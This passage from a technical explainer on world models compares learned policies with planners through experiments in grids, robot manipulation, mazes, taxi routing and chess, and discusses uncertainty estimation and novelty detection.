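When nobody can collect more data, the planner has to avoid the model's errors, so it needs an estimate of where they are. Many methods base this estimate on *ensemble disagreement*, which is how much the predictions differ between several models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The models make nearly the same predictions where data are plentiful, but may disagree where there are no data.

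Two algorithms from 2020 turned such estimates into protection against exploitation. Both train a policy on simulated runs inside the learned model and check the uncertainty u(s, a) at every simulated step. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

MOPO subtracts a penalty, λu, from the reward, where u comes from the spread that the models in the ensemble predict for the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, measures the largest distance between any two models' predictions. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends in a halting state with a low reward, so the policy learns to stay where the models agree.

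In the example with 21 routes, suppose u adds up to 3 along each route behind the table and to 0 along the left route. With λ = 1, an overrated route drops from 9 to 6 and the robot correctly goes left. With λ = 0.2, the overrated route drops only to 8.4 and the robot still chooses it. But if one of the routes behind the table really had a value of 9.5, the robot would reject that route too with λ = 1. In MOPO, a high predicted reward can outweigh the uncertainty, whereas in MOReL, whatever lies beyond an uncertain step doesn't count.

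Both methods approximate the principle of pessimism, and their guarantees hold only if u reflects the model's real error, which an ensemble does not ensure. For the cart whose motor saturates at two volts, all the models could make nearly the same wrong prediction, and then neither method would intervene. The penalty's strength is also hard to choose, because the natural way to check it is to run the policy in the real system.

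### A novelty detector inside the planner

In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) give the planner a separate detector instead of an ensemble. They start from DINO-WM, the model with the large pretrained image encoder, and train a *variational autoencoder* on the same encoded images. This network compresses and then reconstructs its input. It should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score.

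The planner draws random action sequences, and the model predicts the state after each action. The cost of a sequence is

$$L=L_{\text{goal}}+w\sum_i L_{\text{novelty}}(z_i)$$

where L_goal is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, z_i is the i-th predicted state and w is a weight. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them and repeats until the sequences converge.

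The tests used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a pile of particles, a rope or a cloth into a target arrangement. Jing and Boularias deliberately trained on little data from random actions, such as 100 runs of five frames for the cloth. They measured the final distance between the material and its target, averaged over five scenes. The table shows how much each weight changed this distance compared with the same planner without a detector, so a minus sign means a better result:

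| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Jing and Boularias emphasise the result for the best weight on each task. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a user would have to choose the weight beforehand. On rope and cloth, every weight gave better results than planning without a detector. On particles, the gain was small, and the lowest weight made the result worse. The cloth results rise and fall as the weight increases, probably because of chance variation among only five scenes.

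The autoencoder can also miss errors because it scores only the predicted state, while the model's input is a state and an action. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the table and come out at a familiar spot on the far side. The detector adds no penalty, because the predicted state looks normal. In the extreme case of a model that ignores actions and always predicts what the expert would have done next, every prediction looks familiar and the detector never adds a penalty. An ensemble has a better chance of catching such errors, because it compares its members' predictions for the particular action.

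### What a model's surprise can detect

Ensemble disagreement and reconstruction error can warn the planner before the robot moves. A model's *surprise* is available only afterwards, when the robot has seen what happened. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, define it for an agent that keeps a compressed history h_t of past observations and actions. From this history the model predicts a distribution p for the next internal state z_t. When the observation x_t arrives, the model forms a corrected distribution q. Surprise is the divergence between the two:

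$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

It is zero if the observation leaves the prediction unchanged, and it grows the more the model has to revise.

Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to find faulty sensors. When surprise is abnormally high in a vehicle with several sensors, their algorithm looks for the subset of sensors that gives the least surprise and acts on that subset alone. A missing sensor also raises surprise, so they switch sensors off at random during training to get the model used to missing inputs. An agent with only one sensor rejects any observation that the model reconstructs too poorly and acts on the model's prediction instead.

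The tests of sensor selection used simulated robot navigation and driving, with faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images. At least one sensor always stayed intact, and the agent had no information about which ones had failed. Surprise rose with the intensity of the noise. In the navigation tasks, the agent with sensor selection was consistently the most robust of those compared, and in driving it kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed.

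Choosing the least surprising sensors makes sense if a faulty sensor causes the surprise. But if the doorway in the partition has moved, the camera that correctly shows the change will be the surprising one, and an agent that discards that camera's images loses the evidence that the world has changed.

### Detecting novelty for the policy

A faulty camera disturbs the input of both the policy and the model, but sometimes only the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. Surprise does not detect this, because it measures whether an action had the predicted effect and not whether the action was right. Suppose the robot is at (5, 5) in the open grid, with a policy cloned from the route along the walls and a model trained on random trials. The model predicts the next cell correctly whatever the policy does, so the robot can go back and forth between two cells for the rest of the run while surprise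 stays at zero. A new goal causes no surprise either, because the model does not take the goal as an input.

This follows from the definitions, not from experiments. The same is true of the three alternatives below, which all use information about the policy itself.

Engineers can train several policies on the same demonstrations and compare their actions. At (1, 5) all of them should go north, but at (5, 5) they may well differ. Disagreement can be a false alarm, because north and east are equally good moves from (5, 5) to the goal at (10, 10). Comparing policies can also miss a mistake they share. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end could all learn to run right, and their agreement would not be evidence that running right was correct.

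A second option is to estimate how densely the policy's own training data cover the current input. In the grid this is a count, which is zero for (5, 5). For camera images, an autoencoder like Jing and Boularias's could serve the same purpose, provided it is trained on the policy's data and not the model's. If the policy takes a goal, the density has to cover pairs of state and goal, or the estimate will miss new goals. As with the yellow pixel, low density does not prove that the policy will fail.

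The remaining option is to compare the policy with a planner. The model simulates the policy from (5, 5), and the planner searches for a path from the same cell and finds one that takes ten moves. If the simulated policy has not reached the goal after 30, it probably cannot handle this situation. Comparing predicted results instead of single actions avoids false alarms when two moves are equally good. But the comparison depends on the model being right about both runs. If the planner's path leads through state-action pairs that are new to the model, its apparent advantage may come from exploiting the model's errors, so it would be sensible to check ensemble disagreement along the path first.

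The table gives the expected responses in the grid. These too are inferences.

| Situation | Model's surprise | Disagreement among models | Disagreement among policies | Density of the policy's training inputs | Comparison with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (5, 5); models from random trials | Silent | Silent | Probably alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the policy does badly |
| New goal, given to the policy; models from random trials | Silent | Silent | Probably alarm | Alarm if it includes the goal | Alarm if the policy does badly |
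| The doorway moves; models from random trials | Alarm once the robot hits the partition | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent until someone updates the model |
| Planner considers an untried action; models from demonstrations | Silent until the robot takes it | Alarm, unless all the models ignore the action | Silent | Silent | Unreliable |

No single detector catches everything, so a system with both a policy and a model needs at least one detector for each. It also needs to measure surprise to detect changes in the environment.

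### World models as test tracks for policies

Engineers also use world models to test policies, because physical trials occupy a robot and need supervision. At each step, the policy receives an image and chooses an action, and the model generates an image of the result, until the task ends. There is no planner here to exploit the model's errors, but if engineers test 20 policies and deploy the one with the highest score, they are again taking a maximum over predictions.

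Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a video-generating model a good evaluator in *GigaWorld-1*. They took 324,000 short generated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public challenge and chained them into complete episodes. Human annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving a 2 or 3 only if its outcome matched the real robot's. Video quality determined which of those two scores it received.

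Some automatic measures of video quality correlated well with these scores. The correlation was 0.88 for the consistency of the main objects from frame to frame, but −0.45 for the consistency of the background, because a frozen video has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions. A model can therefore do well on a measure like this and still be useless for testing a policy.

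How the actions were fed into a small video model made a large difference to how closely the generated arm followed the real one. The model scored 0.16 on this measure with no action input, and feeding in the actions through an attention mechanism hardly changed the score. Drawing the planned motion as an image aligned with the camera view, and supplying it alongside the video from the start, raised the score to 0.35.

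On closed-loop tasks such as putting a banana in a basket, models from the challenge often overestimated the policy's success rate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models generating plausible videos even when the actions are poor. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, followed the real success rates more closely. However, the paper's headline gain of 14.9% compares averages of six automatic video measures, not success rates, and one of those measures had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores.

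An engineer who wants to improve a policy needs to know how it fails, so agreement on success rates alone would not be enough for many purposes. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the ways policies fail. Their main experiment used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, as the reference. They ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each, in the simulator and then in the world models from matching starting scenes. Experts labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong. The researchers also ran the simulator a second time to measure how much of any disagreement was due to chance.

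For each task, they calculated how well the five policies' success rates in a world model correlated with those in the simulator, and did the same for how often the policies failed at each stage.

| World model | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
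| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |
| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 |

DW05 ranked the policies moderately well but gave almost no information about where they failed. This contrast rests mainly on DW05, because the other six models did not rank the policies well. Each correlation also uses only five policies, three of which are versions of the same one trained on different amounts of data. Still, the second run of the simulator reproduced the failure stages almost as well as the success rates, so the low figures are not just noise.

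DreamDojo's errors could lead an engineer to repair the wrong skill. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed to place a block in 16%. In the runs DreamDojo generated, these failure rates were 6% and 46%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions, such as two positions of an object, between which a policy's success rate in the simulator changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the success rates in the simulator again with new random seeds, to guard against pairs that had qualified by luck. Seven models each predicted the change in success rate for every pair, and 400 of the 420 predicted changes were too small.

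In a simulator, one policy picked up a bottle in every run when the bottle stood at an angle of −60 degrees, and in none when it stood at −80 degrees. Two of the seven models predicted that the success rate would fall by only 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better at −80 degrees.

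## Experiments comparing learned policies with planning through learned models

The conclusions about policies and planners in the 10-by-10 grid came from counting the inputs that the data covered. But neural networks can interpolate between inputs, so only experiments can show how well such counts predict their performance.

### Six methods and one door

Sobal and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of this kind. They trained six methods on 23 reward-free datasets of recorded movement. In their main environment, a dot moves through two rooms joined by a single door. Each method receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the rooms from above and has 200 steps to bring the dot within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room.

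Four of the methods train a policy that takes the goal as an input. GCBC is behaviour cloning with goals. GCIQL also learns how valuable each action is for reaching a goal, and HIQL trains one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. CRL learns which states can be reached from which, and uses this to train its policy. The fifth method, HILP, learns to represent states as vectors whose distances are proportional to the number of steps between the states. It then trains a policy to move in any requested direction among these vectors. The sixth, PLDM, is the planner with a learned model.

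The best dataset has 3 million transitions, in about 30,000 trajectories of 91 steps. Each trajectory starts at a random place and heads roughly in one random direction. About 35% of the trajectories pass through the door. A second dataset of the same size contains only trajectories that stay in one room. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
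|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, no component faced anything important that was missing from its training, and the planner performed worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to predict movement benefits less from good trajectories than a policy does. The way the planner scores plans may also have contributed. It adds up distances to the goal, measured between learned vectors, so a spot just across the wall from the goal can be scored as close even if the route through the door is long.

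Removing the door trajectories takes different amounts of input away from the policies and the model. If a crossing takes three steps, crossings make up about 1% of the transitions in the good dataset. A goal-conditioned policy learns from pairs of a state and a later goal. If crossings are equally likely at any point in a trajectory and no trajectory crosses twice, about 12% of these pairs have the state in one room and the goal in the other.

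Every test trial starts with a pair of this missing kind, and the policy's input stays novel until the dot is through the door. The planner depends on the missing transitions only for the few steps of the crossing, but it cannot avoid them. If the model predicts that the wall continues across the doorway, no plan through the door will score well.

The planner kept 43% of its earlier success rate, while HIQL, the best of the goal-conditioned policies, kept 27%. The planner's lead over HIQL is uncertain, though, because their averages differ by only 8.1 points, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 5.9 points for the planner and 13.8 for HIQL.

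### Why HILP did not need a model

HILP reached the goal in every trial on both datasets without a dynamics model or planning. This is a counterexample to the idea that policies, unlike models, do not generalise.

This is probably because HILP's policy takes a direction as input, whereas the other policies take the goal itself. A goal in the other room is new to those policies, but trajectories within a single room can supply examples of every direction. Displacements helped the policy in the grid in a similar way.

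Sobal and colleagues likewise attribute HILP's success to the structure of its learned space, but only as a hypothesis. No trajectory in the second dataset connects the two rooms, so the data do not determine how many steps apart they are. HILP's encoder must have extrapolated in a way that happened to lead the dot through the door. The hypothesis does not explain why it did so when another encoder might not have.

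### Short, random and small datasets

Shortening the trajectories is a cleaner test than removing the door crossings, because it removes much more useful training data for the goal-conditioned policies than for the model. Sobal and colleagues cut the length from 91 steps to 64, 32 and 16, while keeping the total close to 3 million transitions. The route from the bottom left corner to the bottom right takes about 90 steps, so no 16-step trajectory contains all of it, but the data still covers the individual transitions along the way well.

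The goal-conditioned policies failed on the shortest trajectories, while the planner and HILP still performed well. Pairing states with goals from other trajectories during training did not help the policies.

The results were similar when the dot changed direction at random on every step. The two farthest points of a trajectory were then about 10 pixels apart on average, compared with 28 in the good data, so most training goals were close to the state they were paired with. A random step is as informative about the dynamics as any other, and the planner's performance fell less than that of the goal-conditioned policies.

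The planner also needed the least data. With a few thousand transitions, it succeeded in almost half of the trials and outperformed every policy. This fits the argument behind the theorems on shared models, that each transition helps with every goal. HILP needed more data than the other policies before it reached its perfect score.

Sobal and colleagues then gave two of the trained systems a new task without retraining them. A second dot chased the first along the shortest path, and the first had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. To set this task, they only had to reverse the planner's score and HILP's direction. They could not test the goal-conditioned policies, which only accept a location to move to. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance, probably because moving directly away from a pursuer can lead into a corner, which a planner can detect by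 simulating several steps.

### Mazes that were not in the training data

The planner's clearest advantage came in a second environment, where a ball with momentum rolls through a maze. Each maze is a 4-by-4 grid with half to three quarters of its cells open. Sobal and colleagues collected a million transitions of random actions from 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. They tested each method on 40 other layouts, with the goal at least three cells from the start.

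When trained and tested on a single maze, all six methods succeeded in at least 97% of trials. On new mazes, only the planner performed reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts. Every other method got worse as the number of cells that differed between the test maze and the nearest training maze grew.

Much of this is because the model's targets are local. Each of an open cell's four neighbours is either open or blocked, which gives 16 possible patterns, and the five training layouts together contain 40 to 60 open cells from which to learn them. The best action, however, depends on the whole maze. There are 65,536 ways to divide 16 cells into open and blocked ones, and although many of these break the rules for a valid maze, five training layouts cover almost none of them.

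HILP failed here along with the other policies. The number of steps between two points also depends on the whole maze, so the distances HILP had learned were no longer reliable in a new maze. HILP's direction input had solved the problem of the missing door, where the layout stayed the same.

The model's architecture may also have helped. For the mazes, Sobal and colleagues used a small convolutional network that represents the maze as a 26-by-26 map. Its predictor has three convolutional layers, which together use a 7-by-7 patch of the map to predict what happens at the patch's centre. This design suits local rules very well. The code for the other methods came from existing repositories, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from planning and how much from this choice of network.

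Planning is also slow. A 200-step run in the two rooms took 13.44 seconds with the planner and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL, a factor of about 110. The planner's 67 milliseconds per step would be too slow for a robot that needs 20 commands a second. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a fast policy to imitate the planner, though such a policy could again receive inputs that its training did not cover.

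They also caution that both environments are simple and that the results may not carry over to physical robots. Another limitation is that all the recordings came from some form of random movement, so the actions were always varied, and none of the datasets was as narrow as an expert's demonstrations.

### Composed tasks and moved objects

Zhang and colleagues tested their planning system, World Action Planner, on robot arms. A vision-language model proposes a movement based on the scene. A world model then generates a video of the predicted result, which the vision-language model uses to correct the movement. Finally, the system simulates several similar movements and carries out the one the vision-language model ranks highest.

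In the first set of tests, a simulated arm had to perform two tasks in a row, such as placing one mug on the left plate and another on the right. All the methods had trained on the tasks separately. The main competitor, a large vision-language-action policy called π0.5, succeeded in 95.8% of trials on the separate tasks but 9.6% on the five composed tasks, compared with 72.0% for World Action Planner on the composed tasks.

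π0.5 usually completed the first task and then stopped moving. It was in an unfamiliar state, since no demonstration of the second task started with the gripper where the first task had left it. The instructions were still familiar, because a vision-language model switched the prompt to the second task at the right moment. One composed task supports the idea that the unfamiliar state caused the failures. After putting a bowl in a drawer, the arm only had to close the drawer next to it, and π0.5 succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with at most 4% on each of the other four tasks.

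In the second set, Zhang and colleagues moved the objects on a simulated table. The success rate was 82.0% for World Action Planner and 1.7% for π0.5, which often reached for the old positions.

World Action Planner also used a learned policy in these two sets of tests, but only for local movements such as grasping. In the tests with moved objects, this policy had trained on five demonstrations per task, and it failed when it had to do the whole task alone. The planner first brought the gripper close to the object, where the policy's input again resembled its training data. It could also use the world model to predict how the grasp would continue from several positions. In the task with two mugs, adding these predictions raised the success rate from 54% to 68%.

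### What the vision-language model contributes

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the vision-language model uses its own pretrained knowledge to find the target, break the task into steps and judge the results. The π0.5 policy also builds on a pretrained vision-language model, but it has to turn images directly into motor commands.

Zhang and colleagues also ran comparisons that help separate these contributions. They tested the same vision-language model without the world model, carrying out its proposals directly. To make the comparison fair, they gave it a prompt listing common mistakes to avoid. They also tested SAILOR and GPC-RANK, two earlier methods that start from a policy's actions instead and use a world model to improve or rank them. Both used the same world model and the same kind of judge as World Action Planner.

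| Source of the proposed actions | World model used? | Composed tasks | Moved objects | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (π0.5) | No | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Policy (GPC-RANK) | Yes | 12.0% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Policy (SAILOR) | Yes | 16.4% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | No | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Vision-language model (World Action Planner) | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

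On composed tasks, the vision-language model alone accounts for about half of World Action Planner's lead over π0.5, and adding the world model accounts for the rest. On moved objects, the world model's share is slightly larger.

But the world model helped little when a policy generated the proposals. If every proposal reaches for an empty spot on the table, the world model can at best predict correctly that they will all fail. SAILOR and GPC-RANK started from a smaller policy than π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but the gap in results is too large for policy size to explain much of it.

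The choice of vision-language model mattered less. In tests with moved objects, replacing Gemini 3.0 Flash with GPT-5.4 gave average success rates of 38% without the world model and 79% with it, close to the results with Gemini.

In the tests on a real arm, the task was to place a green or a purple can in a basket, with 20 trials for each. The available training data were the ten failed attempts described earlier, all with the green can, so the policies had nothing useful to imitate. World Action Planner succeeded in 70% of trials with the green can and 60% with the purple one. The vision-language model alone succeeded in 10% with each. It usually failed by driving the can into the basket's rim, a collision that was visible in advance in the generated videos.

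The planning that produces these gains is also slow. The world model needs about 17 seconds to generate one second of video, and comparing nearby alternatives takes two to three minutes. World Action Planner therefore plans only at the start of each subtask. If an object slips, it has to finish the movement before it can respond, unlike a policy that reacts to every new image. The gripper lost the can in four of the 14 failed trials on the real arm.

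### When the model's data came from an expert

Sobal's planner learned from varied actions, and Zhang's world model learned from demonstrations with added noise. Models trained on expert data alone did much worse in the tests by Nam and colleagues, who trained them on four tasks and then changed the goal.

The eight new tasks combine familiar positions and actions in unusual ways. Four of them, such as Avoid-T, require movement through free space, and the other four, such as pulling out the peg, require contact with an object. The table shows how often a model's planning success was lower on a new task than on its training task.

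| Models | Free-space tasks | Contact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five models that receive images | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Three models that receive true positions and angles | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The two kinds of task separate completely in the bottom row, which fits the earlier point about local targets. On Stack-T, one of the contact tasks derived from pushing the T-shaped block, the success rate of the models given true positions fell from 89–93% to 54–71%.

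Some of the loss may have other causes. The new tasks may be harder. The planner also carried out all 25 actions of a plan before observing the environment again, while the planner in the two-room environment replanned after every step. Replanning would have corrected some of the errors.

Planning can still succeed after a large relative increase in prediction error. On Stack-T, the one-step error of one model that received true positions rose by a factor of 476, but planning with it still succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 93% on the original task. The error had been only 0.000005 on the original task, so it rose to about 0.002. A planner can work with inaccurate predictions as long as the best plan still ranks first.

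Nam and colleagues' experiment shows that, even with a learned model, a planner can fail on tasks made entirely of familiar positions and movements if the recordings contain only an expert's actions. They tested no policies, so their results do not show that a policy would have done better. A policy cloned from the same recordings would also have faced a new goal, and probably could not have avoided the block either.

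### What the experiments separate and what they mix together

A planner's success rate depends on its search as well as its model. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier planning method, VLMPC, with the true simulator in place of a learned model and with the same vision-language judge as World Action Planner. Using 16 candidate plans, VLMPC succeeded in 46% of trials on composed tasks and 50% on moved objects. World Action Planner succeeded in 72% and 82% with an imperfect model and six candidates. A perfect model therefore did not make up for a weaker search, so when a planner fails in a new situation, its model may not be the cause.

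Giving a model true positions instead of images removes vision errors, but it also changes how the planner measures distance to the goal. On the original version of a cube-moving task, the three models that Nam and colleagues gave true positions succeeded in 21–30% of trials, while the Sensorimotor World Model, which worked from images, succeeded in 73%. Nam and colleagues suggest that the image-based model's learned vectors may suit the planner's distance measure better. Prediction error therefore shows better than planning success whether a model has learned the dynamics, though only planning success shows whether the model is useful.

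Differences in software add to the uncertainty. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, point out that at least five recent projects each wrote their own version of the same planning algorithm, which makes it hard to tell a better method from a better implementation. Their platform runs goal-conditioned policies and planners in a single evaluation loop and lets researchers change environment properties such as background colour, object size or friction.

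Comparisons between policies and models are more informative when they change one property at a time. A new background colour can disturb both a policy and a model, but new friction may affect them differently. A policy that corrects its course at every step may perform almost as well under the new friction, while a planner that carries out long plans may miss its target. A success rate averaged over both changes would hide this difference.

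The experiment with short trajectories in the two rooms comes closest to a controlled test, because it removed distant goals from the policies' data but left nearly all the model's inputs in place. The planner still performed well and the goal-conditioned policies failed, as expected from the grid. None of these experiments tests the opposite case, in which a situation is familiar to the policy but new to the model. Testing it would require training a cloned policy and a planner on the same expert recordings and running both on the expert's own task. If the grid is a good guide, the policy should outperform the planner, and adding random movements to the model's data should then remove most of the difference.

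## Networks that act as policy and model at once

The experiments so far compared policies with planners that used a separate model, but some networks act as both policy and model. A *sequence model* reads the start of a sequence, such as the first 20 moves of a chess game, and gives each possible next item a probability. If it plays the most probable move, it acts as a policy. But a network that receives only the list of moves also has to work out which moves are legal, and that depends on where the pieces are. Researchers call whatever it uses for this its *implicit world model*. Below, "network" refers to the whole sequence model.

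Researchers can measure separately how well such a network knows the rules and how well it chooses moves, even though it learns both from the same training data. They usually test its knowledge of the rules by checking whether its moves are legal. This covers only part of what a world model does, since knowing that a move is allowed is easier than predicting the position it leads to.

### Why an illegal move can look like a bad one

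Most of these networks train by *next-token prediction*, which applies the logarithmic loss used in behaviour cloning to each next item in the sequence. With enough data and capacity, the predicted probabilities approach the frequencies in the data. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves. In randomly played games, each legal move follows that position about one time in 30 and illegal moves never do, so the frequencies fully separate legal moves from illegal ones. In expert games, one or two moves may account for nearly all the data, so legal blunders have frequencies close to zero, almost the same as illegal moves.

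The same problem arises in the grid if we forbid moves into a wall. At (1, 5), the expert always goes north. Moving west is illegal, and moving south is legal but leads away from the goal. Neither move occurs there in the demonstrations, so training pushes both probabilities towards zero. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make this point about chess and conclude that next-token training on strong games does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

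A network can still learn some rules by comparing positions. Bishops never move along a row in any game, whereas a diagonal move that loses the bishop in one position may be the best move in another. However, the training loss doesn't reward the network for distinguishing illegal moves from blunders within a single position. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also tried a training target that gives equal probability to every legal continuation. Computing this target requires a program that already implements the rules.

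### Othello and taxi routes

The best-known early study of this kind is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in 2023. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and argued that the network represents the board internally and uses that representation to choose its moves. A later analysis found that the network's implicit model of the game was fragmented. Networks trained on random games also followed the rules better than networks trained on good play, as one would expect from how often different moves appear in each kind of game.

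In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict each next turn in routes through Manhattan. They constructed the routes in three ways, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each sequence gives the origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as north or south-west. The most accurate network was trained on random walks, and about 99% of its turns were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' outputs, it bore little resemblance to the real one. The random-walk network also did much worse when they forced it off its predicted route on three-quarters of its moves.

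For two years this was a standard example of a network that predicts well without modelling its environment. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They identified a characteristic pattern of activity for each of 4,516 intersections, and could use these patterns to read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

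To test whether the network uses the pattern they had read, the researchers also edited it. They changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then went straight to the destination in at least one test case. Next, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. This second test gives evidence of a model in the full sense, because it concerns the result of an action and not just whether the action is allowed.

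The network also contains what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination and raises the probability of turns towards it. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. So even within one network, the representation of which turns are legal is partly separate from the mechanism for choosing among them.

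### How a good map can produce illegal turns

If the map is accurate, the illegal turns must have another cause. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to errors in how the network represents the taxi's current position. The network represents thousands of intersections with patterns that overlap in a small part of its internal space. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network may then select a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi actually is.

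The damage is limited because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. If the network mistakes one intersection for another with a similar pattern, the turn it chooses is usually also legal at the true intersection, and the network can recover its position from the previous few steps.

The errors concentrate where training data are scarce. Training rides started 9 moves from the destination, but test rides typically started 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test. The position signal dropped sharply in these states. Overall, the taxi reached its destination in 81% of test rides and made an illegal turn in 8.5%. When the researchers removed the interference from other positions, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on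 the type of failure.

Vafa and colleagues' behavioural result still stands, since a good map doesn't help a passenger if the network misreads it. But the remedy depends on the explanation. If the map were wrong, the network would need more data on the streets, whereas if it loses its position on long rides, it probably needs to train on more of them.

### Legal moves and good moves on unusual boards

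A chess network that receives the whole board does not have to keep track of the position, so it gives a cleaner test of whether a network has learned the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained one by behaviour cloning on about 528 million positions, labelled with the best moves according to Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. They did not restrict the network to legal moves.

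Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in ordinary chess when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on such positions, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White has a king, up to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king.

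| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Legality fell by a few percentage points and agreement with Stockfish by much more. Some of that difference arises because many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, so a sensible move often isn't Stockfish's first choice. Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move, and agreement on them fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% when the positions contained the excluded combinations of pieces.

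The network made four illegal moves in 1,000 of these unusual puzzles, and in all four it tried to move a *pinned* piece, one that is shielding its own king from attack. A pin is less local than most rules of movement because it depends on the whole line from the king through the pinned piece to the attacker, so the network can't detect it from the piece and its destination alone.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play complete games of standard chess and two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps the usual goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played on Lichess, a website that rates players by their results, and in tournaments against five weakened versions of a chess engine.

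| Measure | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournaments | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Place in the tournament, out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |

Playing strength fell the most, but the size of the drop depended on the opponents. The network's tournament rating was 115 points above that of Stockfish at skill level 2 in standard chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. The drop was much smaller against human players on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because humans also rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches for its moves in both variants.

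In Horde, Black's goal changes to capturing all of White's pieces, and the network has no input that indicates this. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess. As White, with the usual goal of checkmate but an army of pawns, it won only 31 of 250. The unfamiliar pieces therefore also caused it difficulty, and seem to have been a bigger problem than the new goal.

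Even at a legality rate of 96%, errors add up over the many moves of a game. If errors were independent, the network would get through 40 of its own moves without an illegal one in 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and only 19% of Horde games. Legality degraded less than strength in these tests, but it would still be too low for a planner that had to simulate a whole game of Horde.

### An opponent that searches for illegal replies

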